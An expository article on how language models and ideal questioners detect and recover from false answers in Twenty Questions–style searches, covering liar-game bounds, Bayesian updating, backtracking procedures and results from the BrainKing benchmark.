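# How language models recover from misleading answers to their own questions, and how recovery is measured

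## What a misleading answer does to a search by questions

Language models often have to ask questions before they can give an answer. A medical assistant asks a patient about symptoms, a repair assistant asks what happens when the driver turns the key, and a model playing Twenty Questions asks whether the hidden thing is alive. In each case the model is a *questioner* that questions an *answerer* (a person, a program, another model or a sensor) to find a *target*, such as a diagnosis, a fault or an object. A *misleading answer* is one that is false of the target and so favours wrong candidates. It usually looks like any other answer, and the questioner bases its next question on it. Researchers who study recovery test whether the questioner then discovers the error, goes back and still reaches the target.

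Bad answers are common in practice. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) surveyed 4,510 US adults, and most reported having withheld at least one of seven kinds of relevant information from a clinician. In troubleshooting, customers can report only what they happened to see. An assistant that asks a clarifying question about a vague request may get a careless reply. Agents, which are models that act through software tools, query databases and spreadsheets, and these can also return wrong answers. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) describe an agent that asks which store had the highest revenue. The tool returns the right amount, $450,000, with the wrong store's name and no error message. Silent errors like this lowered task success by 26 to 39 percentage points across three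 agent frameworks running a GPT model.

### The question loop

The answerer holds a target from a list of possibilities. The questioner asks a question and drops every possibility that does not fit the reply, leaving the *candidate set*. It then decides whether to ask again or stop and give a final answer. A *question budget* usually limits the number of questions. The classic game allows 20 questions, and *MedDialBench* (2026), a test with simulated patients, allows at most 20 turns. When the questioning ends in *MedDialBench*, the doctor model gives its diagnosis in response to a separate prompt.

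Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Game of Thought*, write the candidate set down exactly. Let f(q, s) be the true answer to question q for item s. After questions q₁, …, q_T and replies a₁, …, a_T, the candidate set is

S(H) = { s : f(q₁, s) = a₁, …, f(q_T, s) = a_T }.

If every reply is true, the target always belongs to this set, so the set can never be empty. Everything depends on that "if".

With N equally likely candidates, the uncertainty is log₂ N bits, and a reply that cuts N candidates to M removes log₂(N/M) bits. A question that splits the set in half therefore gives one bit whichever way it is answered. An uneven split can give more than one bit, but it gives less on average. With eight candidates left, "Is it the eagle?" gives three bits if the answer is yes, but seven times out of eight the answer is no and the gain is about 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54. Twenty even splits can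 separate 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidates, which is why people often say that twenty questions are enough for about a million things. Cui and colleagues prove that even splits are optimal in the worst case if the number of candidates is a power of two and the questioner may ask any yes/no question. Finding one item among 2ᵏ takes k bits, and a yes/no question cannot guarantee more than one bit.

Real questions narrow a list more slowly than the theoretical ideal, partly because questions in ordinary language rarely split it evenly. When Cui and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to split a list evenly, it sometimes asked whether the item's name began with a letter from A to M, which is efficient but wouldn't help a doctor. When limited to natural questions, with no added planning method, GPT-4.1 needed 16.2 questions to find the hardest item in a list of 128, compared with seven in theory.

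Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, measured the information gained from each question. They used three models: one asked questions, one answered them, and one eliminated candidates. The target was one of 40 cities, so identifying it required 5.32 bits. Their best questioner, which could see the remaining cities at every turn, averaged 0.78 bits per question. Llama 3.1 8B, which saw only the dialogue, averaged 0.35. Qwen3-8B, with its written reasoning switched off and only the dialogue available, collected answers worth an average of 4.95 bits but found the city in just 8% of games, because it failed to use the information in the conversation. A wrong final answer after a misleading reply is therefore weak evidence that the reply caused the error, unless the result is compared with a *clean run*, the same task with truthful answers only.

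### One false answer

In an invented example, the eight candidates are tiger, lion, leopard, jaguar, wolf, zebra, eagle and shark. The target is the tiger, and three questions that each halve the remaining candidates should find it. The answerer gives one false reply, which would be true of a leopard.

| Question | Reply | Is the reply true? | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a cat? | Yes | Yes | tiger, lion, leopard, jaguar |
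| Does it have a spotted coat? | Yes | No | leopard, jaguar |
| Does it live wild in the Americas? | No | Yes | leopard |

The questioner guesses "leopard". The pair of animals comes from Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), who built a guessing game with wrong answers in *Do Large Language Models have Problem-Solving Capability under Incomplete Information Scenarios?* The second reply removes the tiger, and no later reply can bring it back, because crossing out only shrinks the set. The third reply is true but makes things worse, because it removes the jaguar and leaves the leopard looking certain.

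A question about stripes would have exposed the error, but an efficient questioner will not ask it. Neither the leopard nor the jaguar has stripes, so the question scores zero bits. More generally, if every question splits the current candidate set, each possible reply leaves at least one candidate, so the questioner reaches a single wrong candidate without meeting a contradiction. The bit count does not reveal the error either, because the false reply cut four candidates to two and so scored a full bit.

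(Crossing out is not the only way to keep score. A questioner that merely lowers the tiger's odds can raise them again later, at the price of extra questions.)

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes the general problem. Once a single update excludes the target, every candidate the assistant can still propose is wrong. If the user rejects a proposal, the assistant learns that something is amiss but not which update to blame. In the errors the paper studies, the user's answer is true but the assistant misreads it. For example, a traveller asks for a flight "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant keeps only the flights that leave before six. This damages the candidate set in the same way as a false answer, but it is easier to fix because an assistant that rereads the conversation will find the traveller's actual words. Rereading does not help when the answer itself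 is false, because the only evidence against it can come from other answers.

The false reply also changes which answers the model receives later, because it changes what the model asks. The question about the Americas makes sense only if the animal has spots, and a run of such questions is a *false path*. A test with a fixed transcript cannot produce a false path. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "interactive task" for settings in which the model's own turns affect what it sees later. A search by questions is one such task.

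### Influence, noticing, backtracking, recovery

A single success rate combines four outcomes that can vary separately after a misleading answer. The answer *influences* the search unless the questioner carries on asking about tigers regardless. The questioner *notices* if its words or choice of questions indicate that an earlier answer may be false, for example if it asks about stripes after being told "spotted". It *backtracks* if it puts the tiger and the lion back among the candidates, and it *recovers* if it gives the right final answer.

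None of these steps guarantees the next. A questioner can remark that the spotted coat fits badly with another reply and still guess "leopard". It can doubt a true reply instead of the false one, decide that the animal isn't a cat, and consider the zebra instead. It can reopen exactly the right candidates but run out of questions. It can also guess "tiger" because tigers are famous, without noticing any problem with the replies, and a test based only on final answers will count that as a recovery.

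The best evidence that the stages are separate comes from tool-using agents. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models through 1,920 trials on multi-step tasks, most with one fault planted in a tool. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked normally, so not all of the 58.8% reflects agents noticing the fault.

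Agents that noticed a fault recovered in 55.6% of trials, and agents that did not notice recovered in 55.7%. Kraishan warns against comparing these rates directly, because plausible wrong values were the fault that agents noticed least and also one of the easier ones to recover from. Among faults of the same type, noticing was associated with better odds of recovery (an odds ratio of 1.51). The ratio fell to 1.29 when the analysis also held the model fixed, and was then no longer statistically significant. The experiment counted an agent as recovered if the files, bookings and so on ended up as they did in a clean run, so an agent could read a wrong number, pass it on to the user, and still count as recovered.

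Checking is not enough either. Tao and Yin keep a separate count of agents that fetch fresh evidence after a corrupted reply and then give the corrupted answer all the same, which can happen when the check also returns something false. Even an explicit remark may change nothing. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave models mathematics problems that have no solution. Where Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly offered an answer, it mentioned the underlying difficulty 69.7% of the time; for GPT-4o the figure was 60.4%. (A simple classifier with 75% accuracy did the counting, so these are rough.)

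The obvious way to backtrack is to discard everything and start again, but this can be very inefficient. In a Twenty Questions set-up, Morosini and colleagues found that restarting after a failure took 63.8 further interactions on average, compared with 10.0 for a program that estimated which updates were bad and checked or removed only those. Their simulation kept introducing errors after a restart, so the second attempt could also fail.

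### Answers that are bad without being false

*Do privacy assurances work?* opens with two hypothetical patients. One asks for narcotics for an old injury, although a database shows that another clinic prescribed him hydrocodone and fentanyl four days earlier. The other takes herbal remedies but does not mention them, and the clinician orders an anticoagulant. Both histories mislead the clinician, but a lie affects a search by questions differently from an omission.

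A withheld answer uses up a question without ruling out any candidates, so in principle the target stays in the candidate set. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a simulated user who, with probability 0.2 at each clarifying question, gives a reply such as "I don't remember exactly." A search with withheld answers can still end in a wrong guess, even if nobody lied. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes a game of Twenty Questions in which the answerer repeatedly passed on questions about material and origin, and the model kept pursuing the same unclear line of questioning until it settled on the wrong object.

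Ambiguity is more dangerous because it can mislead the questioner even when both parties are honest. Cui and colleagues give the example of asking whether a person can pick up the Titanic with their hands. The answer is no for the ship and yes for a DVD of the film. If the answerer is thinking of the DVD and says yes, a questioner who is thinking of the ship eliminates the target. A mistake about an item's properties has the same effect. When Cui and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier method that used separate models to sort the candidates and to answer questions, misclassifications often eliminated the target and forced a restart. They removed the problem from their own experiments by using the same stored labels for both tasks.

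*Game of Thought* mainly studies an opponent who answers truthfully but picks the target that will take longest to find. One example has three items (Oppenheimer, Alan Turing and the film *A Beautiful Mind*) and three questions: "Related to codes?", "Is it a movie?" and "Is it a person?" The answer to each question is "no" for exactly one item. If the questioner always starts with the same question, the opponent can avoid the item that a "no" would reveal, so the questioner needs two questions. If the questioner picks the first question at random, it has a one-in-three chance of finishing after one question whatever the opponent chose, and the average falls to 5/3 questions.

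Randomising in this way also shortens the worst searches on realistic lists. With 100 possible diseases, the longest search took 16.8 questions when GPT-4.1 chose its questions freely and 12.2 with the method of Cui and colleagues. But the opponent in these games can only delay the search, because every reply is true. The target always stays in the candidate set, so the model never has to undo an earlier step.

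### The contrast with pushback

A larger body of work studies *pushback*, in which the user disputes an answer the model has already given, often by asking only "Are you sure?" *Room to Reconsider* (2026) measures the cave rate k, the share of correct answers that the model abandons when challenged, and the correction rate c, the share of wrong answers that it corrects. If a fraction a of the first answers was correct, the challenge corrects a fraction (1 − a)c of all answers and makes a fraction ak wrong, so pushback raises accuracy when a is below c/(c + k). Models differ widely in how often they keep correct answers. After a bare "Are you sure?", Lachenmaier and colleagues found that GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers to solvable problems, while a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 kept 56.6%.

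In a search by questions, the model receives the falsehood as information it asked for, before it has any answer to defend. Firmness helps on a pushback test, when a user doubts a correct sum, but it hurts here. A model that keeps trusting the false reply that the animal has a spotted coat ends up guessing leopard. A model facing pushback also knows that something is in dispute, while a questioner with a false answer in its history has to find the conflict among replies that each look fine.

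## What recovery costs an ideal questioner

Mathematicians use the Rényi–Ulam game, which Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam invented independently, to study searches with false answers. Teheux (2014), in *Propositional Dynamic Logic for Searching Games with Errors*, quotes Ulam's version, in which someone thinks of a number between one and a million and a second person tries to find it with yes/no questions. Twenty questions are enough if every answer is true. Ulam asked how many the second person would need if the first could lie once or twice.

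In the general game, the questioner has q questions to identify a target among n candidates, and the answerer may lie at most k times. Both players know n, q and k. The questioner wins only by naming the target with certainty. An ideal questioner never forgets an answer or miscounts the candidates, so the number of extra questions it needs is the minimum for any questioner, including a language model, to be sure of recovering.

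### Counting the lies

If the answerer may lie once, the questioner can rule out a candidate only after two answers contradict it, because a single contradicting answer could be the lie. The questioner's position is therefore described by a pair (a, b), where a is the number of candidates that fit every answer so far and b is the number that fit all but one. A game with n candidates starts at (n, 0). Each answer moves the candidates it contradicts from the first group to the second, or out of the game if they were already in the second. The questioner wins when one candidate is left.

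When j questions remain, a candidate that fits every answer so far can still be the target in j + 1 ways, because the answerer may tell the truth from now on or lie on exactly one of the remaining questions. A candidate with one answer against it can be the target in only one way, because the answerer has no lie left. If there are *a* candidates of the first kind and *b* of the second, the total number of ways is a(j + 1) + b, which Osthus and Watkinson (2007) call the weight of the state in *A Simple Solution to Ulam's Liar Game with One Lie*. To guarantee a win, the questioner needs each way to produce a different string of yeses and noes. Only 2^j strings exist, so the weight cannot exceed 2^j. With n candidates and q questions at the start, the weight is n(q + 1), so the questioner needs n(q + 1) ≤ 2^q.

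For k lies the argument is the same. The answerer can place up to k lies among q questions in C(q,0) + C(q,1) + … + C(q,k) ways, where C(q,i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of q. This gives the counting bound

n · [C(q,0) + C(q,1) + … + C(q,k)] ≤ 2^q.

The table applies it to Ulam's million and to a budget of 20 questions.

| Lies allowed | Fewest questions the bound permits for a million candidates | Most candidates the bound permits with 20 questions |
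|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 25 | 49,932 |
| 2 | 29 | 4,969 |
| 3 | 33 | 776 |
| 4 | 36 | 169 |

Meeting the bound doesn't guarantee that a strategy exists. Five candidates with one lie meet it at five questions, because 5 × 6 = 30 is less than 32, yet the questioner needs six. Five candidates can't be split evenly, and after a two-three split the answerer can choose the reply that leaves too much weight. Such failures are rare on large lists. Cicalese and Rossi report in *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* (2017) that for any fixed number of lies, the questioner can reach the bound on lists whose length is a power of two, with finitely many exceptions. For a million candidates and one lie, the questioner needs exactly 25 questions. For four lies, Auletta, Negro and Parlati proved in *Solution of Ulam's Problem on Binary Search with Four Lies* that 37 questions are enough.

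The 25-question strategy that Osthus and Watkinson describe shows how little checking an ideal questioner does. It begins with 20 ordinary questions about the digits of the number in binary. One candidate fits all 20 answers, and 20 rivals each differ from it in one digit, one for each answer that might have been the lie. The 21st question asks whether the target belongs to a group made up of the leading candidate and 11 of the rivals. If the answer is no, those 11 rivals drop out, leaving the leading candidate and the other nine. Exactly one answer contradicts each of these, so the answerer has used its lie, and four ordinary halving questions identify the target. If the answer is yes, the nine rivals outside the group drop out and the questioner repeats the step with a smaller group.

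Asking every question three times and taking the majority would also work, but it would take 60 questions. The pooled check takes fewer because the questioner only has to find out which answer was false, if any. With 25 questions there are 26 possibilities, so this takes 4.7 bits, in addition to the 19.9 needed to identify the number. Each further lie adds about the same amount. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) gives the total for n candidates and k lies as roughly log₂ n + k log₂ log₂ n questions, which for a million candidates means a little over four questions per lie.

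### What a 20-question budget can guarantee

The 20-question figures in the table assume that the questioner plays perfectly and can ask any yes/no question. On a list of 128 items, an ideal questioner needs four extra questions to handle one lie (11 instead of 7). Cui and colleagues' GPT-4.1 questioner needed 16.2 natural questions for the hardest item even with true answers, which would leave fewer than four of the 20 for recovery.

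The bound is a guarantee for the worst case, in which the answerer places each lie where it does most damage and need not settle on a target in advance. A questioner can do better if the errors are milder or if it only needs to be right most of the time. For example, 10,000 candidates is about twice what the bound permits for 20 questions and two lies, so the questioner is no longer guaranteed to find the target. If the target and the positions of the lies are random, it still has a fair chance, since counting strings of answers shows only that it cannot be right in more than about half of all games.

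Lies are also easier to handle when only one of the two answers can be false. In *LIAR!* (Spencer, 2003), only a "yes" can be false, as with a patient who sometimes says yes to symptoms they don't have but never denies a real one. For a fixed number of lies k and many questions, the questioner can search a list about 2ᵏ times as long as when either answer can be false.

The last kind of mild error is random. Each answer is false with probability ε, whatever the question. Rényi showed that the search then takes about log₂ n / (1 − h(ε)) questions, where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is false. At ε = 0.1, a question that halves the candidates yields 0.53 bits instead of one, and a million candidates take about 38 questions. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) notes that some strategies match this formula up to smaller terms. On average, nearly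 four of the 38 answers would be false, and the search takes about as many questions as one that must withstand four deliberate lies. When errors are frequent, however, random errors can be overcome at any rate below one half, given enough questions, while a deliberate liar can defeat every strategy with a smaller share of false answers.

Spencer and Winkler (1992) proved in *Three Thresholds for a Liar* that the share of lies a questioner can tolerate depends on the rules. If the answerer may lie in a fraction r of all the answers and can choose when to lie, the questioner can win only when r is below one third. The limit drops to one quarter if the answerer sees all the questions before answering any. It rises to one half if the share of lies must stay within r at every point of the game. These limits assume that the questioner can ask as many questions as it needs. With 20 questions and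 six lies, just under a third, the counting bound lets the questioner distinguish at most 17 candidates.

### Why efficient questions hide a lie

An invented game has eight cards, each showing a face, and every combination of hat, glasses and beard appears on exactly one card. A player can find the target with three questions, one about each feature. Each question halves the remaining cards, whatever the other answers are, so each provides one full bit of information.

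The target has glasses, a beard and a hat. The answerer falsely says that it has no hat and answers the other two questions truthfully. The three answers match a different card, the face with glasses, a beard and no hat. As in the animal game, a lie about any one feature cannot produce a contradiction, because each of the eight possible patterns of answers matches one card.

To notice a lie, the questioner has to ask a question whose answer it should already know, such as whether the face has an odd number of the three features. The first three answers imply that it has two, so the reply should be no. The answerer truthfully says yes, so the questioner learns that one of the four answers is false, but not which one. Four cards remain possible: the one that the first three answers describe, in case the fourth answer was the lie, and the three that differ from it in one feature. If the answerer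 can lie only once, its remaining answers are true, and two more questions find the target. That makes six questions in total, the minimum for eight candidates and one lie. If the answerer hasn't lied, the fourth answer agrees with the first three and the questioner can stop.

With enough redundancy, the questioner can fix all its questions in advance. The website Theorem of the Day has an example with 16 numbers, seven questions and at most one lie. Four questions would be enough without lies, and the other three are for checking. For each number there are eight possibilities, because the lie can fall on any of the seven questions or not occur. Since 16 × 8 = 128 = 2⁷, every possible string of seven answers identifies exactly one number and which answer, if any, was a lie. Engineers use the same construction to correct errors in transmitted data.

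Questions like "Is the number of features odd?" are powerful because they combine several facts. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (2004), in *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar*, point out that combining simple questions in this way makes error-correcting codes possible. But few people would ask a patient or a customer such a question, and a questioner who uses plainer ones needs more of them. Cicalese and Rossi note that questions of the form "Is x at most 500?" cannot always reach the counting bound, even with a single lie. To reach it, the questioner has to ask about intervals with two ends ("Is x between 200 and 500?"), or about two such intervals at once if there are two lies.

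Splitting the candidates evenly is therefore a good rule only when the answers are true. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) showed in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* that this strategy, which is close to the best possible with true answers, can perform very poorly when some are false.

### Lowering the odds instead of crossing out

A questioner that expects errors can keep every candidate and adjust the probabilities using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. If the error rate is ε, the questioner multiplies a candidate's probability by 1 − ε when the answer fits that candidate and by ε when it does not, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. When ε = 0, this is the same as crossing out every candidate that does not fit the answer.

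The table follows the eight faces with ε = 0.1. The "false twin" is the face that matches the target except that it has no hat.

| Answer | Target | False twin |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| No hat (false) | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Glasses (true) | 4.5% | 40.5% |
| Beard (true) | 8.1% | 72.9% |
| Hat, when asked again (true) | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Hat, when asked a third time (true) | 72.9% | 8.1% |

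Both faces have glasses and a beard, so the true answers about those features raise the probabilities of the target and the twin by the same factor. The twin stays nine times as likely as the target. Only a question on which the two faces differ can change that ratio. One true answer about the hat cancels the lie and makes the two equally likely. The next brings the target to 72.9%, the same as after three questions in a clean run. The lie has added two questions, and it would have added more if the questioner had asked about glasses instead of the hat.

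Asking about the hat again may not be the questioner's best move. After three answers, it does not know which one was false, and all three seem equally reliable. In a setting with random errors, Jedynak and colleagues proved that the best next question is the one that splits the probability in half, a result that *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) builds on. Here, repeating any of the three questions splits it 90 to 10. "Is it the face with glasses, a beard and no hat?" splits it about 73 to 27, the closest to even of any possible question, and is worth 0.43 bits, compared with 0.21 for asking about the hat again.

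If every answer were guaranteed to be true, the questioner would learn nothing from this question, because it would already know the reply. When answers can be false, checking the favourite is the most informative question it can ask. A true "no" lowers the twin's probability to 23%, the same as that of the target and two other faces, and the questioner can then work out which feature it had wrong.

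*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) compares this gradual method with a cruder one, which repeats each question several times and crosses out the candidates that disagree with the majority answer. Repetition works, but its guarantee is worse. One wrong majority eliminates the target for good, so each question needs more repeats as the search gets longer. Under suitable conditions on the available questions, the gradual method needs only a constant multiple of log₂ n questions, where log₂ n is about the number needed when every answer is true.

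### When the answerer repeats the lie

All this assumes that asking a question twice gives two independent chances of a right answer. That is reasonable for a sensor with random interference, but much less so for a patient embarrassed about drinking or a database with a wrong entry. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) calls an error persistent if the same question always gets the same answer. With independent errors, a questioner can repeat questions often enough to make the problem almost equivalent to one without errors, but *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) describes the general case of persistent errors as much less understood.

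Suppose the answerer in the card game says "no hat" every time. A questioner that accounts for this learns nothing from repeating the question, and the target's probability stays at 8.1%. A questioner that treats each repeat as fresh evidence becomes more confident of the wrong face than if it had not checked. The target's probability falls to 1.0% after the second "no hat" and to 0.1% after the third, while the twin's rises to about 81%.

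Asking a different question about the same fact helps. The answer to "Can you see the top of the head?" depends on the hat, but an answerer who misread the card or misheard the word "hat" may well get it right. If the chance of error is again 10% and does not depend on the earlier mistake, a true answer raises the target's probability to 40.5%, just as a true answer to the repeated question would have. In the animal game, where the target was a tiger and the answerer had said it had a spotted coat, the question about stripes serves the same purpose.

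An answerer who also adjusts the reply about the top of the head is harder to catch. If every answer matches the twin, no strategy can tell the two faces apart. The Rényi–Ulam game avoids this by counting each repetition of a lie toward the limit of k, so a reply given k + 1 times must be true. But someone who sincerely believes something false can repeat it indefinitely, so the questioner needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a blood test or a second witness.

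### Two ways of going back

Keeping a probability for every candidate is impractical when there are very many candidates or the questioner has no complete list. Some procedures instead record their steps and undo the latest ones when the answers contradict each other.

Dhagat and colleagues use a stack, a list in which only the latest entry can be added or removed. Each entry is a group of candidates that the questioner currently trusts to contain the target, and each group is half of the one before. The questioner asks whether the target is in one half of the latest group. If the answer is yes, that half becomes the new entry. If the answer is no, the questioner asks about the other half too, rather than assuming the target is there. Two noes mean the target is in neither half, which contradicts the earlier answer that led the questioner to add the group. The questioner then removes the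 group and discards all three answers.

In the animal game, the questioner trusts "cats" (tiger, lion, leopard, jaguar) and then, because of the false answer, "leopard or jaguar". It asks whether the animal is a leopard and hears no. An ordinary questioner would conclude that it is a jaguar, but this one asks, hears no again, and goes back to the four cats. It repeats "leopard or jaguar?" and this time gets a true no. "Tiger or lion?" gets a yes, and so does "Tiger?" The search takes seven questions instead of three. The questioner never works out which of the three discarded answers was false, and it discards two true ones along with it. But it keeps everything it learned before the false answer, so it does not have to start again.

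The limit of one third comes from the discarded trios. Each trio contains at least one false answer, so at least a third of all discarded answers are false. If fewer than a third of all answers are false, the questioner cannot keep discarding answers forever, and trusted answers build up. Once the latest group contains a single candidate, the questioner keeps asking about it, and each yes confirms it further. With n candidates and a share r of false answers, (2 log₂ n + 1)/(1 − 3r) questions are enough. For 2²⁰ candidates, this is 59 questions if one answer in ten may be false and 410 if three in ten may be.

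The procedure also works for numbers on a line, where the questioner can only ask whether the target is above or below some point. Gourdel, Kociumaka and colleagues (2020) give a short version in *Approximating longest common substring with k mismatches*. In each round the questioner asks about the midpoint of the latest interval on the stack, then asks again about one end of that interval. If the target now seems to lie outside, the questioner removes that interval from the stack. Their answerer is a fast text-comparison program that sometimes makes mistakes. With this much rechecking, the guarantee for 2²⁰ candidates and one false answer in ten rises to 327 questions.

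In Dagan and colleagues' method, the questioner checks for a false answer only when there is a reason to. Suppose the target is 10, on a scale from 1 to 64, and the answerer falsely says that it is over 32. The questioner then asks whether it is over 48, 40, 36, 34 and 33, gets a truthful no each time, and ends at 33, the lowest number the lie left possible. The six answers are consistent with one another, but if all were true, only a target of 33 would produce them, while if only the first were false, any target from 1 to 32 would. The pattern is therefore 32 times as likely if the first answer was false. With ε = 0.1, and ignoring further errors, the odds are about 3.6 to 1 that it was.

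Their procedure turns this warning sign into a rule. The questioner suspects an answer when about log₂ d answers in a row after it all go the other way, where d is the number of the suspect question. For a question near the 20th, that is about four answers. The questioner then asks the suspect question again and continues from the new reply. If the same suspicion returns, the questioner repeats the question, until one reply has come up k + 1 times and so must be true. A second lie in the middle of a run breaks the run and hides the earlier lie until the questioner has found and removed the later one. Before starting, the questioner shifts the scale by a random amount so that an honest search seldom produces long runs.

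After a lie, this questioner needs extra questions to replace the few it asked between the false answer and becoming suspicious, plus one to repeat the original question. The total is close to the four or so extra questions that the counting bound requires. The saving depends on the kind of question. If the questions narrow a range on a number line, a lie that puts the target outside the range makes every later answer point in the same direction, which warns the questioner. Questions about features such as hats, glasses and beards give no such warning, because the answers after a lie are the same as they would be for a character who differs from the target only in the feature lied about. The questioner then has to check its earlier answers without any sign that one was false.

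## BrainKing, a guessing game with wrong answers

Chen and colleagues tested how language models cope with false answers in a game they called BrainKing. It combines Twenty Questions with "Who is undercover", a party game in which players describe a secret word and try to spot the spy, who has a different one. They thought that ordinary Twenty Questions could not show whether a model can recognise a misleading cue, because its answers are truthful, and that games like "Who is undercover" were too subjective to score.

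*Playing Dialogue-Based Games with Large Language Models* (Polly, 2024) describes a 2018 Twenty Questions system by Hu and colleagues that learned to identify 1,000 famous people by choosing from a list of 500 questions. The researchers added noise to the answers to imitate human error, and the system, which had practised with such errors, still won more than 90% of its games. BrainKing's players, in contrast, were general-purpose language models that had to make up their own questions.

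### Building the game

Chen and colleagues took their targets from a public collection of Twenty Questions games made by the research institute AllenAI. They say it contains 78,890 entities, but De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues (2022), who built a test of world knowledge from the same collection in *20Q*, count 78,890 questions, many of which share an entity. GPT-3.5 rated how common each entity is on a scale from 1 to 3, and Chen and colleagues kept the 10,000 most common. Because the pool had fewer entities than they state, this filter removed a smaller share of them than their figures imply.

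GPT-3.5 then wrote a list of at least three categories for each entity, each broader than the one before. For a dog, the list is household pets, terrestrial mammals, and mammals. Chen and colleagues avoided the biological sequence Canis, Canidae, Carnivora because a player who was told "Canis" would guess the dog at once. GPT-3.5 also named the most similar entity, which for a dog is a wolf.

The game has three modes. In easy mode the player learns the narrowest category and gets truthful answers. In medium mode the answers are also truthful, but the player learns only the second, broader category. In hard mode the player learns the narrowest category, but two of the answers are wrong. Easy mode is therefore the clean run to compare with hard mode. In every mode the player may ask up to 20 yes/no questions and make one final guess. GPT-4 answers the questions, even when it is also the player.

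### How a similar entity produces a wrong answer

Suppose the target is a tiger and the player asks whether it is often active in trees. The true answer is no, but in hard mode the answerer may reply as if the target were a leopard and say yes.

Chen and colleagues print excerpts from several games in which the target is a guitar and the similar entity is a violin. The table shows five of the questions GPT-4 asked as the player in hard mode.

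| Property GPT-4 asked about | Guitar | Violin | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has strings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usually played with a bow | No | Yes | Yes |
| Larger than a violin | Yes | No | No |
| Common in rock music | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has frets | Yes | No | Yes |

The replies about the bow and the size are false, and both point to a violin. A player that only crossed out candidates would have been left with the violin or a very similar instrument after three questions. GPT-4 kept asking questions, got replies about rock music and frets, and guessed "guitar" at question 10. Claude 2 was told that the instrument is held against the shoulder and is no larger than a violin, and it needed 12 questions.

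As the first row shows, an answerer that confuses guitars with violins still gives the right reply when asked about strings, because both instruments have them. Only a question on which the two entities differ can produce a misleading answer, so the number of misleading answers a player receives depends on which questions it asks and how many. A player that guesses after three questions may stop before receiving a false answer. Chen and colleagues do not explain how GPT-4 chose which questions to answer wrongly or report how many wrong answers it gave.

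Some of the printed games suggest that such a count was needed. In a medium-mode game, where every answer should have been true, GPT-4 told Falcon-180B that the guitar is typically played with a bow. In a hard-mode game with a human player, the answerer denied that the object making the sound is artificial. That answer is false for both a guitar and a violin, so confusing the two instruments cannot explain it.

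These games are too few to estimate an error rate, but even a low one would matter. If GPT-4 accidentally answered 2% of questions wrongly, about a quarter of 15-question games would contain at least one such error. De Bruyn and colleagues found that GPT-3, an older model, got about 20% of simple questions of this kind wrong. Some of the difficulty comes from the questions. When three people labelled each question in the AllenAI collection on a scale from "never" to "always", their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 57%, where 100% is perfect agreement and zero is chance). Reducing the scale to yes and no removed the disagreements.

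### The player knows that some answers are wrong

In hard mode, Chen and colleagues tell the player in advance that the answerer will confuse the target with another item in the same field. They add that some replies may therefore be incorrect, "especially those more detailed", and that the player may ask more questions. They do not tell the player how many replies will be incorrect.

The warning gives the player a large part of what it would otherwise have to find out. The player has a reason to keep the guitar in mind from the first question, and it already has an explanation when the frets conflict with the bow. Hard mode therefore measures how well a player recovers after being warned, whereas a doctor usually gets no warning that a patient has misremembered a symptom.

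The warning also complicates the comparison with easy mode, because the answers become less reliable and the player's instructions change at the same time. Separating the two effects would take two more conditions, which Chen and colleagues did not run. One would include false answers but no warning, to show whether models detect the problem without being told. The other would include a warning but only true answers, to show the effect of the warning alone. The warning might help a player that usually guesses too early, or it might lead a player to reject true answers.

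### Accuracy with two, three and four wrong answers

Accuracy is the percentage of games in which the player names the target within 20 questions. Chen and colleagues also ran hard mode with three and four wrong answers.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Two wrong answers (hard) | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.9 | 81.2 | 78.8 | 68.4 | 62.5 |
| Claude 2 | 85.4 | 78.7 | 68.3 | 61.0 | 58.3 |
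| BLOOM-176B | 76.5 | 69.3 | 65.5 | 58.4 | 53.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.8 | 69.4 | 63.7 | 55.2 | 45.7 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 68.4 | 61.2 | 55.7 | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Falcon-180B | 55.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 | 37.2 | 31.5 |
| Vicuna-33B | 57.6 | 52.0 | 47.8 | 32.3 | 26.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 37.2 | 32.4 | 24.8 | 13.8 | 7.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 32.2 | 24.8 | 17.4 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 26.6 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 7.1 |
| BLOOM-7B | 43.3 | 36.5 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 3.6 |

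Claude 2 was the best player in easy mode, but it lost 17.1 points in hard mode, while GPT-4 lost 4.1 and took the lead. Falcon-180B won barely half its games in easy mode but lost only 4.0 points in hard mode. Skill at ordinary Twenty Questions therefore does not determine how well a model copes with false answers.

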